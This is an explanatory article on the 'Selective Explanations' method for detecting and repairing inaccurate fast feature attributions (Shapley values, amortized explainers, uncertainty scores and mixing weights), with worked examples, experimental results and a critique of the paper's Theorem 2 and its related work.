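# Selective Explanations: Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon on Detecting and Repairing Inaccurate Feature Attributions

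## Why are fast explanations of model predictions sometimes wrong?

Selective explanations reduce the computation needed to explain the predictions of large machine learning models. Lucas Monteiro Paes and Flavio Calmon of Harvard University and Dennis Wei of IBM Research presented the method in *Selective Explanations* (2024) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. A trained model that needs little computation explains most predictions. The method predicts which of these explanations will be inaccurate and uses extra computation only for those. Lai, Zhang and colleagues had used the same title phrase differently in *Selective Explanations* (2023), to mean showing people only part of an explanation, chosen with human input.

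In the first version of the paper, released in May 2024, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the term "high-quality" for the computationally intensive explanations that the fast ones approximate. They changed the term to "target" in the NeurIPS version. "Target" is more accurate because nearly all the paper's measurements concern how close an explanation is to the target, which doesn't establish whether the target itself is useful.

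### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it pushed the model towards its output. In a classifier of restaurant reviews, the features are the review's tokens (words and pieces of words). In a model that predicts income from census records, they are the columns of the table. The attribution methods discussed here don't need access to the model's internals. They hide some of the features, run the model again and record how the output changes. Each run is called a model inference, and the computation an explanation requires is usually measured by the number of inferences.

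The effect of hiding a word depends on which other words are still visible. Hiding "not" matters much more when "amazing" is visible than when "amazing" is hidden too. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging a word's effect over every possible combination of the other words. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to model predictions in 2017 under the name SHAP.

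Write $h(S)$ for the model's output (say, the probability of "negative review") when the model sees only the features in the set $S$. With $d$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(h(S\cup\{i\})-h(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$, and the sum runs over every set without $i$. The binomial coefficient is the number of such sets of each size. Dividing by it gives every size the same total weight, so the many middle-sized sets do not dominate the sum.

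A model with two features might output 0.5 given neither, 0.7 given only the first, 0.6 given only the second and 0.9 given both. The first feature adds 0.2 on its own and 0.3 when the second is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The second adds 0.1 on its own and 0.2 when the first is already present, so its Shapley value is 0.15. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none, which here is 0.4.

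We can also get the same values by revealing the features one at a time and assigning each feature the resulting change in output. Revealing the first feature first gives 0.2 for both. Reversing the order gives 0.3 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 for the first feature and 0.15 for the second.

The example took four inferences, one for each combination of visible and hidden features. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so an exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ inferences. Ten features need 1,024 inferences, twenty need more than a million, and a review of a hundred tokens would need about $10^{30}$, which is too many for any computer to run.

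### What sampling costs, and how far it wobbles

In practice, people estimate the scores from a limited number of random samples, using methods called Monte Carlo explainers.

Shapley Value Sampling (SVS) draws $m$ random orderings of the features, reveals the features one at a time in each ordering, and averages the credit each feature receives. Each ordering takes $d$ inferences, one for each feature, and all the orderings share one starting inference with every feature hidden, so SVS-$m$ needs $md+1$ inferences. For a review of a hundred tokens, SVS-12 needs 1,201.

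Kernel SHAP (KS) rests on a less obvious fact, that the Shapley values also solve a regression problem:

$$\min_{a}\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(h(S)-a_0-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The regression finds one number per feature so that the sum of the visible features' numbers matches the model's output as closely as possible across all sets. The weights $\mu$ favour sets in which almost all the features are visible or almost all are hidden. KS-$n$ draws $n$ random sets, runs the model once on each and solves the regression for those sets alone. The number of runs therefore doesn't grow with the length of the input, but for an input with a hundred features, KS-25 has to estimate a hundred scores from only twenty-five observations.

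Good estimates are still slow to compute. For their text datasets, Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the target explanations with Kernel SHAP, using 8,192 inferences each (their appendix also prints the figure as 8,912). Doing this for 4,000 Yelp reviews took 20 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 18 seconds per review. That is fast enough for an auditor looking into a single complaint, but too slow for a moderation service that has to justify thousands of decisions as it makes them.

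The obvious way to explain a prediction faster is to draw fewer samples. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how this affects the explanation. They took 500 Yelp reviews and a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a small language model by present standards, and explained each prediction five times, changing only the sampler's random seed. They compared runs using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also counted how many of the five highest-scoring tokens two runs shared.

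| Estimator | Rank correlation between seeds | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS-25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KS-200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KS-2000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| KS-8000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| SVS-25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

At 200 samples, a common setting in the literature at the time, two runs of the explainer on the same prediction shared on average one of their five most important tokens. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the drop was already marked at twenty tokens. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a single word or short phrase can change the label, and the number of phrases grows quickly with length, so a small sample is likely to leave the decisive one untested.

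Two explanations can give words numerically close scores and still rank them in almost unrelated orders. When KS-25 was run with different seeds, the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between two lists of scores, rounded to 0.00, but the rank correlation was 0.04. A low MSE alone is therefore weak evidence that a reader would learn the same thing from both explanations.

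The other detail is the row for KS-8000. It is very nearly the setting that Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose for their text targets, and they explained the same publicly available Yelp classifier. Two runs of such a target agree on the ranking only at 0.63. Some of the disagreement between a fast explanation and its target must therefore come from the target. (Their 18 seconds against the 123 in the table presumably reflects differences in software and batching, since the number of inferences is about the same.)

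### Learning to predict the scores

Sampling computes each explanation from scratch, even though inputs resemble one another. For example, words like "awful" count against a restaurant in most reviews that contain them. An amortized explainer is a model that learns such patterns to predict the attribution scores. The heavy computation happens once, on a set of training examples, and each later explanation takes about one inference.

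Yang and colleagues built an amortized explainer for text. They computed SVS-25 scores for a collection of reviews, then trained a BERT model with a single linear layer on top to reproduce them. About 5,000 training reviews were enough for good results. The explainer took less than 50 milliseconds per review, compared with 3.47 seconds for KS-200, and Yang and colleagues reported speedups of up to 60 times. It was also more accurate on Yelp, where its rank correlation with SVS-25 was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for KS-200 and 0.51 for KS-2000. On MNLI, a dataset in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, its correlation was only 0.42, lower than the 0.60 for KS-2000.

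These figures are from 2023 and cover one small family of models. Yang (2026) reprints them unchanged in the doctoral thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment* and adds no larger model.

An amortized explainer uses no random seed when it runs, so it always returns the same scores for the same review. This removes the instability, but with a correlation of 0.61, the scores can still contain substantial errors, and those errors recur on every run. Yang and colleagues suggested that the explainer may miss rare words that further sampling can find. When they used its scores as the starting point for SVS and added five sampled orderings, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.71. Five orderings without those starting scores gave 0.69.

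### Why noisy training labels do less harm than one would expect

Training an amortized explainer takes thousands of labels, and making them all accurate takes too much computation. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed that inaccurate labels, which are faster to compute, also work as long as their errors average out to zero.

Let $f(x)$ be the explainer's prediction for input $x$ and let $\tilde a(x)$ be a noisy label, such as the outcome of a short SVS run. Let $\bar a(x)$ be the average label one would get by repeating that run indefinitely. The expected squared error in training then splits into two parts:

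$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\tilde a(x)\|^2=\|f(x)-\bar a(x)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde a(x)-\bar a(x)\|^2.$$

The cross term from expanding the square vanishes because the labels' deviations from their average cancel out. The last term is the noise. It does not contain $f$, so training the explainer can reduce only the term before it. The best possible prediction is $\bar a(x)$, the average label, which equals the true Shapley value if the labels are unbiased.

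In the two-feature model, an SVS run with a single ordering yields either (0.2, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.1), each half the time, and both are wrong. An explainer trained on many such labels cannot predict which ordering the sampler drew, so the prediction with the smallest average error is the midpoint, (0.25, 0.15), which is the correct attribution.

Bias does not average out in this way. Suppose a faulty estimator always overstated the first score by 0.05. The prediction that best fit the training data would then be 0.30 instead of the correct 0.25, and more training examples would only bring the explainer closer to 0.30.

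Covert and colleagues saw both effects in experiments on photographs, where they divided each image into 196 patches and treated each patch as a feature. An explainer trained on KS-512 labels was about as accurate as running Kernel SHAP on each image with 20,000 samples, roughly forty times as many as each label used. Kernel SHAP is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. They also tried SGD-Shapley, which solves the regression problem in gradual steps and has a known, lasting bias. Its labels often had the lowest squared error of the three kinds they compared, but they produced the worst explainer, which was less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures.

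Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained all their amortized explainers on SVS-12 labels. These labels meet Covert's condition because averages over random orderings are unbiased. But the condition describes the best predictor, and a real explainer falls short of that, so its explanation for any particular input may still be poor. Noise in the labels slows learning, and they had only 2,000 training examples per dataset. For text, they followed Yang and colleagues in computing each token's score as a linear function of its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the language model, but the true scores may not be linear in the embedding. Training also minimises the average error over all examples, which can be low even when the explanations for a few inputs are bad.

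### A review the explainer misread

The paper's opening illustration is one of those inputs, a Yelp review that calls a pizza place better than most chains but "not amazing on the cheese", with a rather bland crust. The classifier labels the review negative, and in the target explanation, "not amazing" counts towards that label. The amortized explainer misses the phrase, and its scores have an MSE of 0.31 from the target. The selective explanation mixes the amortized scores with freshly sampled ones, which recovers the phrase and reduces the MSE to 0.07. In the May 2024 version, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also list "Better than" among the expressions that the amortized explainer got wrong.

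They chose this review as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Someone using the amortized scores to check whether the classifier had interpreted the review correctly would wrongly conclude that one of the plainest complaints in the text had no effect on the prediction. They couldn't detect the error from the scores alone, because inaccurate scores look just like accurate ones, and running the explainer again would return the same scores.

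## How does the method predict which explanations are inaccurate?

In selective prediction, a model answers only where it is likely to be right and passes the rest on, usually to a person. A program that reads X-rays, for example, might report on the clear images and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply this idea to explanations, but they handle the doubtful ones with additional sampling instead of human review.

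The method uses an uncertainty score, which is higher for inputs whose explanations are likely to be less accurate. Classifiers already provide one through their predicted probabilities. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a label a probability of 0.99, the label is wrong about 1% of the time, and at 0.55 it is wrong almost half the time. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, treat this estimate as the baseline that any other forecast of a classifier's errors has to beat. By contrast, the feature scores from an amortized explainer don't indicate how accurate they are. An explanation also contains many scores, and the uncertainty measures that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found in the literature were for classification or for regression with a single output, so they propose two new ones.

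### Deep uncertainty

Training a neural network involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples come in random order. Deep uncertainty measures how much an explanation depends on this chance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues train $k=20$ amortized explainers in the same way with different random seeds, then compute

$$s^{\text{deep}}(x)=\frac{1}{dk}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\text{Amor}^1(x)_i,\dots,\text{Amor}^k(x)_i\bigr).$$

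Here $\text{Amor}^j(x)_i$ is the score that explainer $j$ gives to feature $i$, and $d$ is the number of features. The variance is large when the 20 explainers give a feature very different scores, and the sum combines the variances of all the features into one number. (Averaging over features requires only the factor $1/d$. The additional $1/k$ shrinks the result equally for every input, so it doesn't change their order.)

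In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) had already used an ensemble of trained explainers to estimate uncertainty. They trained each explainer on a different random resample of the training data and used the spread of each feature's scores as its uncertainty. On 100 unseen images of handwritten digits, the spread correlated with how far the explainer had misranked a pixel's importance. Five explainers were enough for a significant correlation, and a hundred gave a stronger one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite this work only as an example of an amortized explainer. They go beyond it by condensing the spread into one number per input, which they need to decide whether to recompute the whole explanation.

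### Learned uncertainty

Deep uncertainty requires training, storing and running 20 explainers. Learned uncertainty needs only one more network, which predicts the error directly:

$$s^{\text{learn}}\in\arg\min_{s}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\bigl|\,s(x)-\ell\bigl(\text{Amor}(x,y),\text{MC}^n(x,y)\bigr)\bigr|^2.$$

For each training input $x$ with model output $y$, $\ell$ is the MSE between the amortized explanation and a Monte Carlo explanation made with $n$ inferences. The network $s$ learns to predict $\ell$ from the input alone, so it can estimate $\ell$ for a new input without sampling. It is small, with a single hidden layer three times as wide as its input. For text, its input is the average of all the token embeddings.

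The gap to the target explanation would be a better quantity to learn, but computing targets for the whole training set would require the computation the method is meant to avoid. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider learned uncertainty "less grounded" than deep uncertainty, but justify using it because it requires less computation.

### From a score to a decision

The operator chooses the coverage $\alpha$, the fraction of inputs that keep their amortized explanations. The threshold is then the $\alpha$-quantile of the uncertainty scores on the calibration data:

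$$t_\alpha=\min\{t:\Pr\nolimits_{\text{cal}}[s(x)\le t]\ge\alpha\}.$$

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a coverage of 80%, $t_\alpha$ is the 800th smallest uncertainty score. A new input keeps its amortized explanation if its score is at or below $t_\alpha$.

Only the order of the scores affects the decision. Doubling every score would also double the threshold, so the same inputs would pass. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe an uncertainty score as the likelihood of a low-quality explanation, but neither of their two uncertainty scores is a probability. The threshold controls the amount of computation, not the error. If it were set to pass 80% of inputs, those inputs would keep their amortized explanations even if every one were badly wrong.

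### The experiments

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets and two text datasets. UCI-Adult contains census records with 12 features, which a model uses to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. UCI-News describes online articles by 58 features, which a model uses to predict whether an article will get more than 1,400 shares, the median. For both, they trained a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network. For Yelp, they explained the same BERT classifier that Yang and colleagues used. For Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, they explained a published classifier built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

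Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon split 4,000 examples from each dataset into 2,000 for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The amortized explainers were multilayer perceptrons for the tabular data and linear functions of the token embeddings for the text data.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon computed the targets for the tabular datasets by running Kernel SHAP until the estimates converged, which took 3 hours 46 minutes for UCI-Adult and 4 hours 30 minutes for UCI-News. For the text datasets, they stopped at 8,192 inferences, and computing the Toxigen targets took almost 19 hours.

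### How well the scores find the errors

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon then compared each uncertainty score with the actual error, the MSE between the amortized explanation and the target. Spearman's correlation measures how well the score ranks the explanations by error, and the threshold depends on this ranking.

| Spearman's correlation with the error | UCI-Adult | UCI-News | Toxigen | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
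| Learned uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Deep uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.04, so the differences between the two scores are much larger than the noise. Learned uncertainty, which takes less compute, is better on three datasets and especially good on text. It does poorly on UCI-News, where deep uncertainty does almost twice as well. An operator with a new dataset could find out which score works better only by computing some targets.

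Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared both scores with a perfect selector, which accepts explanations in order of their true error, lowest first. This selector marks the best possible result, but it can't be used in practice because it needs the target for every input. On Yelp and Toxigen, the explanations selected by learned uncertainty had an average error almost as low as the perfect selector's. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a related theoretical result, that a classifier's distance from a perfect selector depends on how well it can predict its own mistakes.

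The NeurIPS version shows this comparison only as curves, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues also gave numbers for 50% coverage in the May 2024 version. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, since the two halves must average to the whole.

| Dataset | Average MSE, all inputs | Average MSE, accepted half | Average MSE, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | 0.014 | below 0.003 | above 0.025 |
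| UCI-News | 0.032 | below 0.025 | above 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | below 0.07 | above 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | below 0.007 | above 0.057 |

On UCI-Adult and Toxigen, the error in the rejected half is about eight times that in the accepted half. Selection is most useful in cases like these, where a minority of inputs accounts for most of the error. On Yelp the ratio is only about two because the errors are spread more evenly across reviews, and many of the accepted explanations are still inaccurate. Learned uncertainty already came close to the perfect selector there, so a better uncertainty score could add little.

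All these results measure error by MSE, but most readers of an explanation look at which features come first. In their appendix, Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeat the comparison using the rank correlation between the amortized explanation and the target. They find that explanations with the lowest MSE don't always have the best rankings, and that some with a high MSE have good rankings. The two measures agree on UCI-Adult and Yelp but not on UCI-News and Toxigen. So on Toxigen, where learned uncertainty predicts the MSE almost perfectly, accepting the explanations with the lowest uncertainty doesn't reliably select those with the best word rankings.

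One possible reason is the size of the attribution scores. If hiding words barely changes the classifier's output, these scores are all close to zero, and an explainer that predicts values near zero has a low MSE however it ranks the words. Inputs with large attribution scores allow larger errors, so an uncertainty score that only detected such inputs would already correlate with the MSE. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't compare their uncertainty scores with such a baseline. They note, however, that one could train learned uncertainty to predict the rank correlation, or a mixture of both measures.

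### Explainers can agree and be wrong

Deep uncertainty detects disagreement, and disagreement is only one part of the error. Let $\overline{\text{Amor}}(x)$ be the average explanation over all possible training seeds. For a fixed target, the expected squared error of one explainer is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\text{Amor}(x)-\text{Target}(x)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|\text{Amor}(x)-\overline{\text{Amor}}(x)\|^2+\|\overline{\text{Amor}}(x)-\text{Target}(x)\|^2.$$

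Deep uncertainty estimates the first term on the right, up to a constant factor. The second term is the bias that all the explainers share, and comparing them with one another cannot reveal it. Suppose the correct attribution for a model with two features is (0.25, 0.15) and all 20 explainers output (0.10, 0.30). The explainers rank the two features in the wrong order and have an MSE of 0.0225, but the deep uncertainty is zero.

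Shared bias is a particular concern for the text explainers. Fitting a linear function by least squares normally has a single best solution, which training approaches from any starting point. If the 20 runs use the same labels and train for long enough, they should produce nearly the same explainer, and all of them will miss whatever a linear function cannot represent. The correlations of 0.69 and 0.55 show that some useful disagreement remained, but shared bias may help explain why deep uncertainty did worse than learned uncertainty on text. Schwab and Karlen's resampling would avoid part of the problem, since explainers trained on different examples differ even when each training set has a unique best solution, but it would not remove a bias that comes from the linear form.

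### What the learned score predicts

Learned uncertainty can detect shared bias, because it compares the explainer with something outside it. The comparison is with a noisy Monte Carlo explanation, though. Noise that averages out to zero did little harm when the task was to predict the attribution scores themselves. Here the network predicts a squared distance, and squared noise doesn't average out. If the Monte Carlo errors are unbiased and independent of the explainer, then

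$$\mathbb{E}\|\text{Amor}(x)-\text{MC}^n(x)\|^2=\|\text{Amor}(x)-\text{Target}(x)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\text{MC}^n(x)-\text{Target}(x)\|^2.$$

The network therefore learns to predict the explainer's error plus the sampling noise. This noise can change which explanations are selected because it varies with the input. If it were equal for all inputs, it would raise every score by the same amount. The noise is greater where the effect of a word depends strongly on which other words are visible, as with "not" and "amazing". The method might then reject an accurate amortized explanation because sampling is noisy for that input, and the fresh samples it draws would be noisy too.

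Figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters on Yelp. Two runs of SVS-25 on the same review differed by an average MSE of 0.01, so each run's MSE from the true values is about 0.005. SVS-12 uses about half as many orderings, so its MSE would be about 0.01. The amortized explanations have an average error of 0.11 on Yelp. If the two groups computed MSE in the same way, noise makes up less than a tenth of the error that the learned score predicts. Noise could still make up most of the error for individual reviews, and there is no comparable estimate for the other datasets.

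Another weakness is that Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained the uncertainty network on the same 2,000 examples as the amortized explainer. An explainer usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the network learns from errors that are smaller than those it must predict, and that may occur on different kinds of inputs. The linear text explainers have few weights relative to the number of training tokens, so they can't overfit much. The multilayer perceptrons for the tables can overfit more, which may have contributed to the correlation of 0.23 on UCI-News, where each explanation has 58 scores. Training the uncertainty network on examples not used to train the explainer would test whether sharing examples lowered the correlation.

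If a second network can predict where the explainer goes wrong, the explainer might be able to use the same information to avoid the error. Gollakota and colleagues proved a precise version of this idea for classifiers that choose between two labels. A forecast can beat the classifier's own estimate of its error only if the classifier's probabilities are systematically wrong for some identifiable group of inputs, and a good forecast helps to find that group. The proof doesn't carry over directly to attribution scores, because the size of a squared error doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

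Gollakota and colleagues also point out that error forecasts are most useful when they draw on information the original model lacked. The uncertainty network has a similar advantage on the text datasets. It is nonlinear and receives an average over the whole text, while the explainer is linear and receives one token's embedding at a time. The network's success on Toxigen and Yelp may partly reflect the explainer's simplicity. A more flexible text explainer might make fewer errors, and the remaining ones might be harder to predict.

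### Intervals with a statistical guarantee

Neither uncertainty score bounds the error of an individual explanation, for example by guaranteeing that it is within 0.05 of the target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that selective prediction makes it possible to control the explainer's performance "with guaranteed performance", citing 2017 work on classifiers by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv. That guarantee concerns the average error of the accepted answers, and obtaining it requires measuring actual errors on a labelled sample and setting the threshold accordingly. The quantile formula uses no measured errors, so by itself it guarantees only the approximate share of inputs that keep their amortized explanations.

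Conformal prediction attaches error bounds to the output of almost any model. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues applied it to fast explanations in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (2023). They trained a regression model to imitate SHAP, then compared its scores with the true SHAP scores on separate calibration data. With 999 calibration examples and a confidence level of 95%, the method takes the 950th smallest error for a feature, then adds it to and subtracts it from each new score to form an interval. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the interval contains the true score at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the regression model is inaccurate, but the intervals will then be wide.

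They tested the approach on 30 tabular datasets and measured the intervals as a fraction of each feature's range of SHAP scores. On their version of the Adult data, the average interval was about 0.02 of the range when they imitated SHAP with gradient-boosted trees, and 3.8 times the range with a multilayer perceptron. An interval that wide is valid but useless, though most of the width came from unimportant features. For the ten most important features, the perceptron's intervals averaged about 0.1 of the range.

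Each interval covers only one feature, so it gives a weak guarantee for a whole explanation. If an explanation has twelve scores and each interval fails for a different 5% of inputs, the intervals are all correct for only 40% of inputs. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, therefore compute a single interval for the similarity between the whole approximate explanation and the true Shapley values. Users can reject an explanation if the interval extends below the similarity they require. This method is similar to learned uncertainty but adds an error bound.

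These papers make selective explanations less novel. Monteiro Paes and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied selective prediction with a more accurate fallback to feature attribution, and they don't cite either conformal paper. The 2023 paper came out before their first version, and Alkhatib and colleagues presented the 2024 paper in September 2024, between the May version and the NeurIPS conference. Estimating the accuracy of a fast explanation and using the estimate to accept or reject it were therefore not new. The other half of the method, repairing the rejected explanations, does not appear in the conformal papers.

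The 95% conformal guarantee is an average over inputs, so the intervals could hold for 99% of short reviews and 80% of long ones. Conformal prediction also requires true scores for the calibration data. In their 2023 experiments, Alkhatib and colleagues used tree-based models, for which a special algorithm computes SHAP scores quickly. For the Yelp classifier, computing 1,000 calibration targets would take about five hours at the speed that Monteiro Paes and colleagues report, though the operator would do this only once for each model. Those targets are noisy, so the intervals would cover the result of another long Kernel SHAP run, which may differ from the exact Shapley values.

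Conformal methods often scale each interval by an estimate of the input's difficulty, so that easy inputs get narrower intervals. Deep or learned uncertainty could serve as that estimate, which would combine the two approaches. The difficulty estimates that Alkhatib and colleagues tried in their 2023 experiments did not significantly change the intervals' width, but none of them was trained on the explainer's own errors, as learned uncertainty is.

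## How does it repair them, and how much do they improve?

The obvious way to repair an explanation that is probably inaccurate is to discard it and sample a new one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the old explanation and average it with the new one. For each recomputed input, the user receives a mix of the amortized and Monte Carlo explanations:

$$\text{IG}(x)=\lambda\,\text{Amor}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{MC}^n(x).$$

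The combination weight $\lambda$ is the amortized explanation's share of the mix. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call this mix an explanation with initial guess.

The idea comes from shrinkage estimators in statistics, for which *Selective Explanations* cites two 1981 papers by H. H. Lemmer. A shrinkage estimator moves a noisy measurement part of the way towards a prior guess. For example, a restaurant whose only three ratings are all five stars is probably not quite that good, so a review site will usually get closer to the truth by moving the restaurant's average towards the typical rating in the city.

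### Why a mix can be more accurate than either explanation

Let $A$ be the squared error of the amortized explanation and $V$ the expected squared error of the Monte Carlo explanation. If the sampling errors average out to zero and are independent of the amortized explainer, the expected squared error of the mix is

$$\lambda^2A+(1-\lambda)^2V.$$

This is smallest at $\lambda=V/(A+V)$, where it equals $AV/(A+V)$, or $\lambda A$. With $A=0.03$ and $V=0.06$, the best weight is 2/3 and the error of the mix is 0.02. Although the Monte Carlo explanation is twice as inaccurate as the amortized one, adding some of it reduces the error by a third, from 0.03 to 0.02. Mixing can at most halve the error of the better explanation, which happens when both are equally inaccurate.

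The mix also keeps part of every mistake in the amortized explanation. Suppose the amortized explainer gives "not amazing" a score of 0 and the sampler correctly gives it 0.3. With $\lambda=0.5$, the user sees 0.15. The same weight applies to every word in the review, so the method can't fully correct this phrase while relying on the amortized scores for the rest.

### Choosing the weight without a target

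An operator can't calculate $A$ or $V$ because both depend on the target explanation, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the best $\lambda$ from the calibration data instead. They sort the 1,000 calibration inputs by uncertainty score, divide them into bins of equal size and fit one $\lambda$ per bin. Amortized explanations tend to be less accurate in the bins with high uncertainty scores, so those bins should get a smaller $\lambda$ if the sampler is equally accurate in every bin. They don't report how many bins they used.

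To replace the missing target, they run a Monte Carlo explainer a second time on each calibration input. This reference run, written $\text{MC}^{n'}$, was SVS-12 in all their experiments. The weight for a bin is the one that brings the mixes closest to the reference runs. The squared distance is a quadratic function of $\lambda$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the paper's Theorem 1:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\sum\langle \text{MC}^n-\text{MC}^{n'},\ \text{MC}^n-\text{Amor}\rangle}{\sum\|\text{MC}^n-\text{Amor}\|^2}.$$

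Both sums run over the calibration inputs in bin $i$. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the products.

Suppose a bin contains one input with two features. The amortized explanation is (0.5, 0.1), the Monte Carlo explanation is (0.2, 0.4) and the reference run gives (0.3, 0.2). Then $\text{MC}^n-\text{MC}^{n'}$ is (−0.1, 0.2) and $\text{MC}^n-\text{Amor}$ is (−0.3, 0.3). The numerator is 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The mix is (0.35, 0.25), and its squared distance to the reference run is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for either explanation alone.

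When a bin contains several inputs, $\lambda_i$ is a weighted average of each input's best weight. Inputs count for more if their amortized and Monte Carlo explanations are further apart. The reference run has to use fresh random samples, because if the operator reused the original Monte Carlo explanation, the numerator would be zero and the formula would always discard the amortized explanation.

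Once the operator has fitted the weights, the method only has to look up the right bin for a new input, without another reference run.

### How close is the fitted weight to the best one?

The paper's Theorem 2 compares $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i^{\text{opt}}$, the weight that the operator would get by using the targets themselves. Let $\mu$ be the expected squared distance between the Monte Carlo and amortized explanations, and $\mu^*$ the expected squared distance between the reference run and the target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that $\mu$ is greater than zero, that no explanation is longer (as a vector) than $Cd$ for some constant $C$, and that the tolerance $\epsilon$ is greater than $\sqrt{5\mu^*}/\mu$. For a bin with $|Q_i|$ inputs, they then state that

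$$\Pr\bigl[|\lambda_i-\lambda_i^{\text{opt}}|>\epsilon\bigr]\le e^{-\mu^2|Q_i|/(4Cd)}+e^{-\mu^4\epsilon^4|Q_i|/(400Cd)}.$$

The probability of a large error in the weight falls exponentially as the bin grows, provided the reference run is accurate and the two explanations being mixed differ enough.

The theorem can't be correct in exactly this form, because its bound depends on the units of the model's output. Expressing the output in percent multiplies every attribution score by 100 and $\mu$ by 10,000 but leaves both weights unchanged. The larger $\mu$ makes the stated bound far smaller, and a large enough change of units would bring it close to zero for any tolerance, even in a bin with one input.

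One of the errors in the proof is easy to locate. The difference between the two weights is

$$\lambda_i^{\text{opt}}-\lambda_i=\frac{\sum\langle \text{MC}^{n'}-\text{Target},\ \text{MC}^n-\text{Amor}\rangle}{\sum\|\text{MC}^n-\text{Amor}\|^2}.$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the numerator with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but they multiply the two squared lengths input by input before summing. That works for a bin with one input and fails for larger bins. If a bin has two inputs and all four differences are the same vector of length 1, the numerator is 2, while their bound is $\sqrt2$. (A later step also uses the distance from the target to the amortized explanation where the proof needs its distance to the reference run.) Summing the squared lengths separately gives a correct bound:

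$$|\lambda_i^{\text{opt}}-\lambda_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{\sum\|\text{MC}^{n'}-\text{Target}\|^2}{\sum\|\text{MC}^n-\text{Amor}\|^2}}.$$

This supports the same qualitative claim. The fitted weight is close to the best weight if the reference run's error is small compared with the distance between the two explanations being mixed.

The text experiments used SVS-12 for both the reference run and the Monte Carlo explanation that is combined with the amortized one, so the reference was no more accurate than that Monte Carlo explanation. If the amortized explanation is also about as accurate as SVS-12, the corrected bound is about 0.71, which is very loose for a weight that should lie between 0 and 1.

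The fitted weight should still be good, because the errors in the reference runs are independent and average to zero. They partly cancel, so the typical gap shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs in the bin, it would be at most about 0.07 instead of 0.71, which would increase the mix's expected squared error by only about 2%. A noisy reference run is therefore sufficient if it is unbiased and the bin is large. Under these conditions, the expression from the faulty step in the proof is a valid bound on the typical gap, though not on the largest possible one.

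### Effect on the average and the worst errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared mixing to plain replacement, which sets $\lambda$ to 0. They used KS-32 as the Monte Carlo explainer for the tabular datasets and SVS-12 for text. On UCI-Adult and Yelp, the Monte Carlo explanations were more accurate than the amortized ones, and mixing had a lower error than replacement.

On UCI-News and Toxigen, the Monte Carlo explanations were less accurate than the amortized ones. This is unsurprising for UCI-News, since KS-32 has to estimate 58 scores from 32 observations. On both datasets, plain replacement increased the average error, while mixing reduced it. An operator who replaced the doubtful explanations without checking the sampler would have run extra inferences and made the explanations worse.

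Mixing was unlikely to lose this comparison, because the method can set $\lambda$ to 0 or 1 and use one explanation alone. On the calibration data, the fitted mix is therefore always at least as close to the reference runs as either explanation. The same should roughly hold for new inputs from the same source.

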